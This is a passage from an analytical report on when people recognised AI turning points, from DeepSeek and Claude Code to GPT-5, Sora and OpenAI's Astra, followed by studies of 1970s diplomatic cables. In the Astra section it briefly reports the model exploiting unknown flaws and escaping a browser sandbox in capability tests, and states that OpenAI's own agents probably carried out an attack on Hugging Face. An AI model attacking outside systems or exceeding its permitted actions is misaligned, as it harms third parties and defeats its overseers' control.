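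The people who finally reacted had therefore recognised that something important had happened, but often for a partly wrong reason. According to the market commentary that Taboga cites, investors feared that if companies could train leading models so cheaply, analysts had overestimated the demand for chips. That fear depended on how much cheaper DeepSeek's training was. Comparing one DeepSeek training run with OpenAI's annual spending made it look about 900 times cheaper, but comparing it with estimates for single American training runs made it at most a few dozen times cheaper.

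### The figure after later disclosures

Later evidence has mostly supported the reported number of chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training compute to V3's published size and amount of training text, and estimated about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. This shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but the test could not detect a false statement about the amount of text, which outsiders cannot verify.

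Other developers have since published figures of the same order. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million hours on the faster H100 chips for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. It also lists $0.53 million for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model. In this stage, a model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. A later peer-reviewed account, which Taboga cites, gave about $294,000 for the same stage of R1. Adding this to V3's total yields $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" is about right as the cost of R1's final runs but wrong as the cost of developing the model.

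The dollar comparison is less reliable than the comparison of chip-hours. According to Willison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another open model, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about 11 times as many as V3. The Stanford AI Index put its training cost at about $170 million, 30 times V3's total. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the price per chip-hour, which works out at about $5.50 in the Stanford estimate, against the $2 DeepSeek assumed. Neither price is an error, because the two calculations used different methods and chips, but a reader who compared only the dollars would have overstated DeepSeek's efficiency almost threefold.

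Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the total cost of its research. Taboga notes that most of the evidence for the company's efficiency comes from the company itself, and that later analyses have raised doubts about it.

### Amodei's claim that V3 was the real innovation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI and DeepSeek, published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025. He called V3 "the real innovation" and said that it should have made people take notice a month earlier, adding in brackets "we certainly did". He thought R1 "much less interesting" as engineering, because it added a second stage of training that OpenAI had already used for o1.

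He was writing two days after the market fell, when DeepSeek had already attracted attention. He cites no memo or message from December, and no public Anthropic document from that month seems to support him. His co-founder Jack Clark wrote a newsletter issue on the subject, *DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed* (Clark, 2025), but it appeared on 27 January. By the standard applied to OpenAI's staff, his remark is a self-flattering recollection.

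Amodei's remark is still easy to believe. Karpathy, Willison and AI News had noticed V3 on the day it was announced, and only an unusually inattentive competitor would have missed what the hobbyists were discussing. He claims little, however, since laboratories routinely notice their rivals' models. He does not say that anyone at Anthropic expected V3 or its successor to move markets, and he described the fall in Nvidia's shares as "baffling".

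Amodei also denied that V3 had changed the economics of AI. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching the American models of a year earlier should cost three to four times less. He judged V3 about a factor of two worse than those models, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 cost five to nine times less, roughly the drop he considered normal.

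He also distinguished the cost of the training run from DeepSeek's total spending. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, worth about $1 billion. On that basis, he concluded that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. He did consider it new that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. In this report's terms, his view was that informed people had recognised good engineering in December and that the public had raised something close to a false alarm in January.

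Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because investors were asking why his company needed so much money. But later events support his view on chips, as Taboga finds that demand for them did not decline in the eighteen months after R1. Use of Chinese and open-weight models did rise sharply, and American laboratories responded in part by releasing open models of their own. If the episode was a turning point, it was more of one for open models than for the chip industry.

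### The case for R1-Zero

Others thought the more important result came in January. Along with R1, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason without being shown how. Developers usually began teaching a model to reason with worked examples that people had written or checked. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, DeepSeek skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained V3. Simple rules awarded points for a correct final answer or a program that ran as it should, and for laying out the response in the required format.

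R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer procedure used to correct this in R1. It starts from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternates reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. The team behind ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles for AI, judged R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because it suggested that developers might not need human examples at all.

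A Chinese reply to Amodei, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, accused him of acknowledging the innovation in V3 while refusing to recognise the one in R1. The disagreement depends partly on what the large laboratories already knew. OpenAI had not published its method for o1. If OpenAI and Anthropic had already found privately that pure reinforcement learning worked, they learned nothing new from R1-Zero, and Amodei could honestly call R1 a replication. For everyone else, R1-Zero was a published method with a model they could download and test. Amodei's essay never mentions R1-Zero, and an outsider cannot tell from it which results Anthropic already had.

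The two releases are also hard to separate. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, but it had already used an R1-series model to improve V3's answers, and it disclosed this in the December report. Anyone who read that report closely knew that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model.

### Explanations for the delay

Judging by the dates, the Christmas holidays explain only a small part of the silence after V3, though they are the simplest explanation. Specialists reacted on 26 December, during the holidays. Investors were back at work by the first week of January and had more than two ordinary weeks before R1, but the sell-off came only at the end of the month. The holidays may have done some lasting damage to V3's publicity, because it was old news by the time editors and fund managers returned.

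DeepSeek's November preview shared many of R1's features but attracted little attention, so it helps to test several other explanations. *Apocalypse Not*, a newsletter issue from around New Year, said the preview had "mostly flown under the radar".

| | R1-Lite-Preview, November | V3, December | R1, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to use | On the web, 50 messages a day | On the web | On the web and in a phone app |
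| Reasoning visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main comparison | o1-preview | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
| Weights available | Promised | Yes | Yes |
| Published cost of training | No | Yes | Readers used V3's |

Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention because it was the first model to show users its chain of reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the answer. But R1 was not the first, since DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview had shown its reasoning two months earlier. Visible reasoning may have helped R1, but it was not enough to make the preview famous.

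The comparison with o1 has the same weakness, because people had already compared R1's preview with o1-preview. It was probably more persuasive in January, because OpenAI had released the full o1 only the month before, and Futurism opened its report on R1 with DeepSeek's claim to have matched it. V3 had caught up with models that were several months old, while R1 came close to the newest reasoning model on sale at a small fraction of its price, and independent developers could check this. To that extent investors had learned something new in January, and their reaction was less delayed than the date of the cost figure makes it seem.

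The phone app is the explanation that best fits the dates. DeepSeek released it five days before R1, and share prices fell as the app reached the top of the charts. Free access alone cannot be the reason, because both earlier models were free on the web. An app ranking is public, simple and constantly updated, so people with no technical knowledge could see that something was happening. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, wrote that week that R1 felt on a par with OpenAI's best public model and was free in the app. But five days without R1 was too short a time to show whether the app would have risen on its own.

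DeepSeek's nationality was the same in November, December and January, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. It could have slowed recognition by making people distrust the company's claims. Mowshowitz wrote that when Chinese companies did something impressive, there was "no clear path to us hearing about it in a way we can trust". It could equally have enlarged the reaction once outsiders had tested R1. Taboga makes a suggestive comparison with a later Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, markets reacted almost at once, and the Chinese competitor Zhipu AI lost 35.1% of its value. By then investors remembered DeepSeek and knew that such a release could matter.

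News about spending may also have contributed to the fall. On Friday 24 January, the last trading day before it, Meta announced that it would raise its capital spending to between $60 billion and $65 billion, as RADII reported. Anyone who believed that DeepSeek had built its model for $6 million could now compare that figure with Meta's much larger budget.

The dates suggest that the holidays were not the main cause, and that neither free access nor visible reasoning was enough on its own. The effects of the app, the price, the downloadable weights and the comparison with the full o1 can't be separated by date, because DeepSeek introduced all four between 15 and 20 January. Separating them would require a similar model with only some of these features, or daily records of what individual investors were reading before they sold.

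## Comparing cases: late recognition, timely recognition and false alarms

ChatGPT and DeepSeek's V3 are poor evidence of how often participants misjudge events, because both became famous partly by surprising people. Neither would be a case of delayed recognition if OpenAI's staff had guessed a million users and Nvidia's shares had fallen on 26 December 2024. More cases like these would repeat the bias, so a useful comparison also needs false alarms and events that people recognised promptly.

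The six cases below meet two conditions. A participant left a dated, written record of what they thought of the event before anyone knew the outcome, and a named source later judged the outcome or supplied evidence for judging it. Recollections can add detail to a case, but they aren't enough to include it.

| Event | What participants said at the time | When recognition came | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
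| Transformer paper, 2017 | A better and faster way to translate; one reviewer expected wide effects on language processing | Before the conference met, among specialists | Turning point, with a wider reach than the reviewers described |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | A "limited research preview", though "indispensable" to its makers | December 2025 to February 2026, among programmers | Turning point in programming, but perhaps because of later models |
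| "The takeoff has started", June 2025 | AI had begun to speed up its own development | Still in dispute | Too vague to grade |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | A leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Doubts within a day | False alarm as a single event |
| Sora app, September 2025 | The "ChatGPT for creativity" moment | None that lasted | False alarm; OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Might have reached, then had reached, a written danger threshold | Within days of the tests | Too recent to grade |

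### The transformer and Claude Code

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Earlier translation systems mostly worked through a sentence one word after another. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate all the words to one another at once, which makes it much faster to train. *Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with results on two translation tasks. This looks like a case of late recognition, since most people first encountered a transformer five years later, in ChatGPT.

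The reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017) published by NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, suggest that at least one reviewer recognised the paper's importance early. This reviewer called the work "already the talk of the community" and reported that many people were trying to reproduce it. The reviewer had spent a long time rebuilding the model and expected improvements of this kind to affect the whole field of language processing "almost instantly". The other two were more restrained. One put the gain at about one point on BLEU, a standard score for translations, and asked for clearer definitions. The other summarised the paper as an approach to machine translation and hoped for a more detailed version.

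Weary Travelers' blog post *Attention is all you need*, written when the paper of that name had about 94,000 citations, credits the paper with starting the revolution in language models and changing image recognition too. A personal blog is a weak authority, but the citation count supports its assessment. Specialists had therefore recognised an important paper before the conference met, though none of the reviews mentions images or a general-purpose system that anyone could talk to. The enthusiastic review is only modest evidence of foresight, because reviewers praise many accepted papers that people soon forget.

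Claude Code is a better candidate for late recognition. It lets developers hand programming tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, which searches and edits files, writes code and runs tests. Anthropic released it in February 2025 and announced it second, after a new model, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. The company called it "an early product" and said it wanted to learn how developers used Claude. Willison covered the launch the same day and also put the model first.

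Anthropic gave a stronger hint in the announcement, writing that its own team already found the tool indispensable and that in early tests it had finished in one pass tasks that normally took a person 45 minutes or more. Boris Cherny, who built the tool, recalled in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that his first demonstration got two reactions from colleagues, "because no one understood that this would be it". According to the same article, a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal version on the day he released it. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny remembered Amodei asking whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

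Amodei expected AI to change programming sooner than it did. According to Puck, he predicted in March 2025, weeks after the launch, that AI would write 90 percent of all code by the middle of the year, which did not happen. Yet by Cherny's account, he was surprised by the enthusiasm for the product that later did most to bring about the change.

Wider recognition came the following winter. In January, Fortune (2026) described excitement "rarely seen since ChatGPT's debut", although it put the tool's release in February 2024, a year too early. The best-dated change of mind is that of Karpathy, who had noticed V3's cost on the day DeepSeek published it. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in October 2025 he said of AI agents, "They just don't work." In November he still wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand. By December he wrote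 only about 20 percent that way.

If the turning point was the release of Claude Code in February 2025, programmers took about ten months to recognise it. Karpathy's account makes the lag much shorter. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and credited better models. On that view, he was right in October and recognised the change within weeks. Cherny, speaking in spring 2026, likewise said that the shift had started six months earlier. Neither man offers a measurement, and Cherny's employer sells the product, but they agree on the date and neither chose the release of Claude Code.

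The tool and the models probably both mattered. Programmers could not have delegated long tasks to the improved models without some program like Claude Code, and the February version may have taught Anthropic what to improve. The case counts as late recognition if the test is whether people saw the product's importance at launch, but not if the test is whether they missed a capability that already existed. Karpathy also suspected that more than a tenth of engineers were going through the same change while only a few percent of the public knew of it, so the public's delay in recognizing it had only just begun.

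### GPT-5, Sora and "the takeoff has started"

Altman raised expectations for GPT-5 well before its release on 7 August 2025. In February he promised that the leap from GPT-4 would be "similar" to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Futurism. On the eve of the launch he told journalists that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). He also called it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. At the unveiling he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*).

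Doubts about GPT-5 emerged within a day of its launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) noted that Altman had spent months building up the launch as a seminal moment. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, judged the model an incremental step on benchmarks and "very on-trend". Mowshowitz, in his own *GPT-5*, wrote that everyone could agree the jump was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that the launch was botched and overhyped.

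Understanding AI argued that disappointment was inevitable whatever OpenAI did, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each brought something so consequential. The newsletter also denied that OpenAI had done anything in particular to hype GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise in February. But much of the expectation came from the name. OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4, including o1 and o3, and Wildeford repeats a rumour that the company had considered calling each of those two "GPT-5". GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3 but a large one on the original GPT-4. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Altman's comparison may therefore have been roughly right about two years of progress, and the false alarm was the expectation that this progress would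 arrive on one day in August.

Some of the disappointed then erred in the other direction. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* described a growing media consensus that GPT-5 showed AI hitting a wall. Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, as saying that many people in Washington were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Mowshowitz called this a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", in which a poor first impression made people underrate a good model, much as a good app had made them overrate R1. He added that use of OpenAI's models rose after the launch and that the stock market barely reacted. Karpathy changed his mind four months later, which is strong evidence against the wall, at least for programming.

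The mistaken pessimism may not have changed much. Mowshowitz feared that it would lead officials to neglect AGI, but he pointed out that the administration had chosen its policy on chip exports before GPT-5 existed. He thought the launch gave people with settled opinions a new talking point.

Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, is the clearest false alarm of the six. On the day it launched, 30 September 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that it felt to many at the company like the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment, and that creativity "could be about to go through a Cambrian explosion". Four days later he wrote that the pace of the changes to come reminded him of ChatGPT's early days, and that people were generating far more video per user than OpenAI had expected.

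Early demand seemed to bear him out. Sora reached the top of the US App Store, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Downloads peaked at more than three million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to figures from the analytics company AppFigures cited by IBTimes UK. On 24 March, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. AP (2026) noted that Sora had gone viral and had also alarmed Hollywood.

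OpenAI closed Sora partly because people lost interest, but there were other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. A company with spare chips might have kept a shrinking app running. The Sora researchers went on working on simulated worlds for training robots, and AI video may yet change creative work through other products. The comparison with ChatGPT still fails, because ChatGPT's success had led OpenAI to find more computing power for it.

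DeepSeek's app had also topped the App Store, in January 2025. Anyone who concluded from this that a top ranking marks a turning point would have misjudged Sora.

Altman's largest claim is also the hardest to assess. On 10 June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In discussions of AI, a takeoff is the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025). Some readers wondered what new result at OpenAI had prompted the essay, while others accused him of hype.

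Altman's claims in the rest of the essay are milder than its first line. He wrote that scientists were using AI to do research faster, including research on AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. He thought that progress would look like one smooth curve to the people living through it. If so, there is no distinct turning point to recognise, and the claim that the takeoff "has started" refers to one moment in a gradual process.

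He repeated the claim on a podcast in July 2026, saying that "we are now in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) covered the remark on 27 July. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he again said that no single moment had been the tipping point, but he also said the present was one of the "decisive periods" in which the curve could go either way. The repetition shows that he had not changed his mind, but it isn't an independent judgement.

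On 30 November 2026 Altman's rival Amodei published an essay calling for a speed limit on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, summarises Amodei's main worry as the possibility that AI was nearing recursive self-improvement without human involvement. If AI was only nearing that point, then by the strict definition Altman had declared the takeoff more than seventeen months too soon. By Altman's own looser definition, under which AI tools need only help researchers build better AI, his claim was true when he made it and would probably have been true a year earlier.

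The dated predictions in the essay are easier to check. Altman expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. Landymore mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. If mathematicians uphold it, the first prediction came true on time. That would support Altman's view of the trend, but it would not show that a takeoff had begun by June 2025.

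### GPT-6 Astra and a threshold written in advance

OpenAI had decided what would count as a dangerous model long before it had one. In December 2023 it published its Preparedness Framework, a document that sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions that each requires. In cybersecurity the top level is Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

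- The model can find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, and write working attacks on them. It must do this for flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI published that post on 7 August 2026. The company said that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in its unreleased model Astra. It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and was the first model the company had placed at that level.

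The first announcement shows how a rule can shorten the recognition lag. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, without waiting until it was sure. Confirmation took another 25 days. In that time, Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that required turning known flaws into attacks. The testers worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While solving it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

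The decision led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features at first. In this case, the people involved knew what they were looking for and recognized it early enough to act.

OpenAI was also grading its own model against its own rule. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, but the evidence in the September post covers only a browser, an operating system and the V8 tests. OpenAI may have had more evidence, but outsiders could not check from the post how it got from these examples to "many". A threshold of this kind also measures what a model can do, not whether its release will change the course of cybersecurity. By December 2026 Astra had been out for about three months, too short a time to judge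 that effect.

People had no agreed rule for deciding whether Astra was AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores on the foundation's latest set of puzzles, both published on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test setup and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works from. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. More testing would not settle the matter, because the parties had never agreed which setup counted or what score would amount to AGI.

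A written threshold also covers only what the people who wrote it thought to test. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Limits of a hand-picked set

The two possible cases of late recognition were less late than they looked. Specialists noticed the transformer almost at once, and programmers may have recognised useful coding agents within weeks of having them, but both groups misjudged how far the effects would reach. Early enthusiasm was an unreliable guide, because Claude Code and Sora both attracted it and only Claude Code lasted. People who had to get work done kept using Claude Code, which set it apart at the start, although this difference is easier to see now than it would have been in February 2025.

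Astra is the only one of the six cases for which someone had written criteria in advance. That fits the idea that written thresholds speed up recognition, but one case can't establish it. OpenAI was also testing Astra intensively just after the Hugging Face attack, so it might have reacted as quickly without a framework.

Six chosen cases cannot show how often participants are wrong. All three announced moments come from Altman, who has products to sell and capital to raise, so they may reveal more about him than about AI developers in general. Requiring a dated record also biases the selection, because launches and bold claims are well documented, while people who think an event is trivial seldom write that down. The turning points that participants missed most completely are therefore the least likely to qualify. Claude Code is included only because Anthropic happened to describe it in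 a launch announcement.

The set also leaves out the ordinary events that people rightly ignored, so it cannot show how well anyone distinguishes turning points from other events. Measuring that requires a large collection of events chosen without regard to their outcome, and a record of what people thought of each at the time.

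## Archive studies: how well contemporaries pick out historic events

Nobody has assembled such a collection for AI. The closest equivalent is the US State Department's cables from the 1970s, when the department began storing them electronically. The department and its embassies sent most of their important news by cable, along with routine information such as officials' travel schedules. Decades later, the department's historians chose a small number of the cables for *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), a series that by law must give a reliable account of foreign policy.

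Risi and colleagues compared the two collections in *Predicting history*, their test of Danto's claim. Of the 1,952,029 cables from 1973 to 1979, the historians had selected 1,723, or one in 1,133.

### Two ways of picking out the cables

Because no one had asked the diplomats which cables would interest historians, Risi and colleagues inferred how important each cable had seemed to its author from the author's markings. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables, and the team settled on 22 relevant marks. The label "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable, raised its importance score, as did a secret classification. A tag for administrative business lowered the score.

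The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's ideal chronicler. It used the diplomats' marks, the date, the sender, the subject labels and the text, which a separate program had summarised as a mixture of 500 topics. The model combined many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a cable, with each new tree added to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices among them, then tested it on the cables from 1979.

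They judged both methods by precision, the share of flagged cables that the historians later selected, and recall, the share of selected cables that the method had flagged. Flagging every cable gives perfect recall but very low precision, while flagging only the surest one tends to give high precision but very low recall. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

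| 1979 cables | Diplomats' marks | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later selected (hits) | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, not selected (false alarms) | 753 | 173 |
| Not flagged, later selected (misses) | 151 | 141 |
| Not flagged, not selected | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Precision | 17 ÷ 770 = 2.2% | 27 ÷ 200 = 13.5% |
| Recall | 17 ÷ 168 = 10.1% | 27 ÷ 168 = 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Neither method did well, but the marks were about 42 times better than chance at picking out historic cables. Of the 770 marked cables, 17 were historic, whereas a random draw of 770 cables from 1979 would include less than half of one on average. The model found only ten more historic cables, so it improved on the marks mostly by raising 580 fewer false alarms.

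The two methods also found mostly different cables, with only three hits appearing on both lists. A reader with both lists would have had 41 of the 168 historic cables. Even these results slightly overstate what was possible at the time, because for each method the researchers reported the cut-off that gave the best F1, which nobody could have identified in 1979.

### Why a good score fails when historic cables are rare

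When Risi and colleagues tested the diplomats' marks on equal numbers of historic and ordinary cables, the F1 score was 0.86. Keeping the marks the same and adding ordinary cables lowered the score to 0.33 at fifty ordinary cables per historic one, 0.24 at a hundred, and 0.05 in the full collection.

A score's precision falls when historic cables are rare. Suppose a score flags 90% of historic cables and 20% of ordinary ones. In a sample of 100 of each, it would produce 90 hits and 20 false alarms, for a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.86. In 1979 there were 168 historic cables and 321,486 ordinary ones. The same score would produce 151 hits and about 64,300 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.2%.

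A stricter cut-off removes false alarms but also hits. At the published cut-off for the diplomats' marks, the method correctly left 99.8% of the ordinary cables unflagged, but the 0.2% it wrongly flagged outnumbered the 17 hits by 44 to 1. For half of the flagged cables to be historic with the same number of hits, it could have wrongly flagged only one ordinary cable in about 19,000.

Even the 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because someone who flagged every cable in the balanced sample would score 0.67.

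### What the cable study measured

Scoring individual cables can understate how well diplomats recognised historic events. An embassy might send dozens of cables about one negotiation, and the editors of FRUS would print only a few of them. The rest count as false alarms, even though the diplomats who wrote them had recognised the event correctly. Of the ten cables that scored highest on the diplomats' marks, eight concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution and the second treaty to limit strategic arms.

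Risi and colleagues checked how much this mattered for the model by reading all 200 cables it had flagged. Of the 173 false alarms, 83 dealt with the same subjects as the hits. Counting those 83 as correct raises the model's precision from 13.5% to 55% and, by the researchers' calculation, its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. They report no such count for the diplomats' marks, so the 2% figure probably understates how often the diplomats were right about events. Some of the misses may be misleading too, since an unflagged cable may concern a negotiation that flagged cables covered.

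The model did miss at least one important cable. The historians selected an unclassified, administrative cable about a policy that barred the department from hiring gay people. It is the only one of its kind in the FRUS volumes for those years, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of any cable the historians chose. Its importance comes largely from the later history of gay rights, which nobody could have known from reading the cable.

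Diplomats mark a cable secret or urgent to show the recipient how to handle it that day. A private message from a foreign leader needs protection even if nothing comes of it, and the two false alarms that scored highest on the diplomats' marks were reports of such contacts. The diplomats were not predicting which events would prove historic, so their marks do not show that they misjudged history 98% of the time. They might have done better or worse if someone had asked them directly for such a prediction.

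The historians' selection, used throughout as the correct answer, is itself a judgement. The Declassification Engine's *Machine Made History* describes an earlier project at Columbia University that compared one historian's judgement with the volume of cable traffic. Statisticians searched 1.7 million cables from 1973 to 1977 for bursts of messages about a country or subject. Before seeing their results, Daniel Sargent, a Berkeley historian of the period, ranked 49 events by their importance for what came later.

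Sargent made three judgments that another historian could reasonably have made differently. The fall of South Vietnam came fourth among the bursts, once the team had removed two that merely reflected office routine, but Sargent placed it 31st because he thought the war's outcome was already inevitable. He placed the 1976 defeat of China's radical Gang of Four seventh, although he noted that Americans had barely noticed the power struggle at the time. He left the Egyptian president's 1977 visit to Jerusalem, second among the bursts, out of his top ten because he counted it as part of the later Camp David negotiations.

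Nobody knows how often historians would agree on such choices, a question Risi and colleagues raise but do not answer. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues observe in *Predicting the Past* (2025) that few historians have tested their judgement by predicting what unopened records will show. If two teams of editors would have chosen substantially different cables for FRUS, even a perfect reader of the 1979 cables could not have matched the published selection.

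The trained model is also an odd substitute for a contemporary. It was trained on choices that historians made decades after 1978, which no one in 1979 could have consulted. But its only information about events came from the cables, which contain far less than Danto's chronicler would know. The evidence from Risi and colleagues supports the claim that the marks and text of a cable are a poor guide to whether historians will later select it. This is narrower than their conclusion that Danto was "substantively correct".

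### From cables to AI announcements

Rarity has the same effect in AI, because companies and researchers announce far more models and results than there are turning points. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one announcement in 200 proves to be a turning point. Even a perceptive expert, who recognises four out of five turning points and wrongly calls only one in twenty of the other announcements historic, would raise about twelve false alarms for every turning point she recognised. Over 90% of the announcements she called historic would not be turning points.

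The percentages from the cable study do not apply to AI. The ratio of one in 1,133 reflects how many cables embassies sent and how many documents FRUS had room to print. The diplomats wrote in confidence and had nothing to sell, while many of the people who announce AI breakthroughs own shares in the companies that made them. A company's praise for its own product may therefore be weaker evidence of importance than a "Cherokee" label. It could also be stronger evidence, since the company has tested the product and outsiders have not.

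The cable study also measured first impressions, because the diplomats marked each cable once, when they sent it. People in AI can change their minds as evidence arrives, as OpenAI's staff did within days of ChatGPT's launch, and the study cannot show how quickly people make such corrections.

### Warnings before Iran and Afghanistan

After a surprise, investigators often conclude that officials overlooked available warnings. Scholars of intelligence have called this the First Law of Intelligence Failure. The warnings may be a few revealing messages among thousands of routine ones, or a pattern across many messages that nobody puts together.

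In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) tested both forms on cables from the same archive. They examined the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, both in 1979, and used the quiet years from 1973 to the mid-1970s for comparison. After removing duplicates and damaged texts, they had about 31,300 cables on Iran and 14,200 on Afghanistan.

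They used a language model to turn each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar lists. To find revealing messages, they took 90 days of cables at a time, grouped similar ones and looked for those that fitted no group. They repeated this with nine settings and kept the cables that fitted no group in at least three.

Unusual cables were no more common before the two crises than in the quiet years, and they were slightly more frequent in the first half of the period. Some of the early ones look like warnings now, but an official who had raised the alarm each time would have been wrong for years. In 1974 and 1975, cables reported that the Afghan government was unstable and that Soviet influence in its army was growing, but that government survived until April 1978. Others, from 1973 and 1976, reported student unrest in Iran that did not spread.

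Kern and colleagues calculated the average meaning of each month's cables and how widely the cables varied, then searched for abrupt shifts in either. They found a modest difference. Shifts became more frequent as the crises approached, especially for Afghanistan, but they were no larger than earlier ones. For Iran, the number of shifts ranged from four to eight depending on the settings of the analysis.

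The study's main weakness is that an unusual cable is not necessarily informative. One cable that stood out strongly was about trade in dried apricots. The method could also miss an important warning if it was worded like a routine political report. Kern and colleagues had only diplomatic cables, whereas analysts at the time also had secret intelligence. The researchers also ran no statistical tests, because they could not fix a date on which success turned into failure. Their results are evidence against a sudden rush of strange messages before a crisis, but cannot show that no useful warning existed.

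Connelly, Hicks and colleagues had already studied Iran more closely in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* (2021), combining memoirs and documents with counts of cables and measurements of their tone. They found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but stressed their seriousness too late, and that officials in Washington were distracted by other events.

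The dates Kern and colleagues give allow a rough estimate of the recognition lag. In May 1977 the State Department judged the Shah stronger at home than at any time in his 26-year rule. Deadly protests began in the city of Qom in January 1978. On 9 November the American ambassador sent a telegram titled "Thinking the Unthinkable", in which he discussed the Shah's possible fall and the role Ayatollah Khomeini might play afterwards. The Shah left Iran 68 days later. If that telegram counts as the embassy's first clear recognition, the lag from the Qom protests was about ten months.

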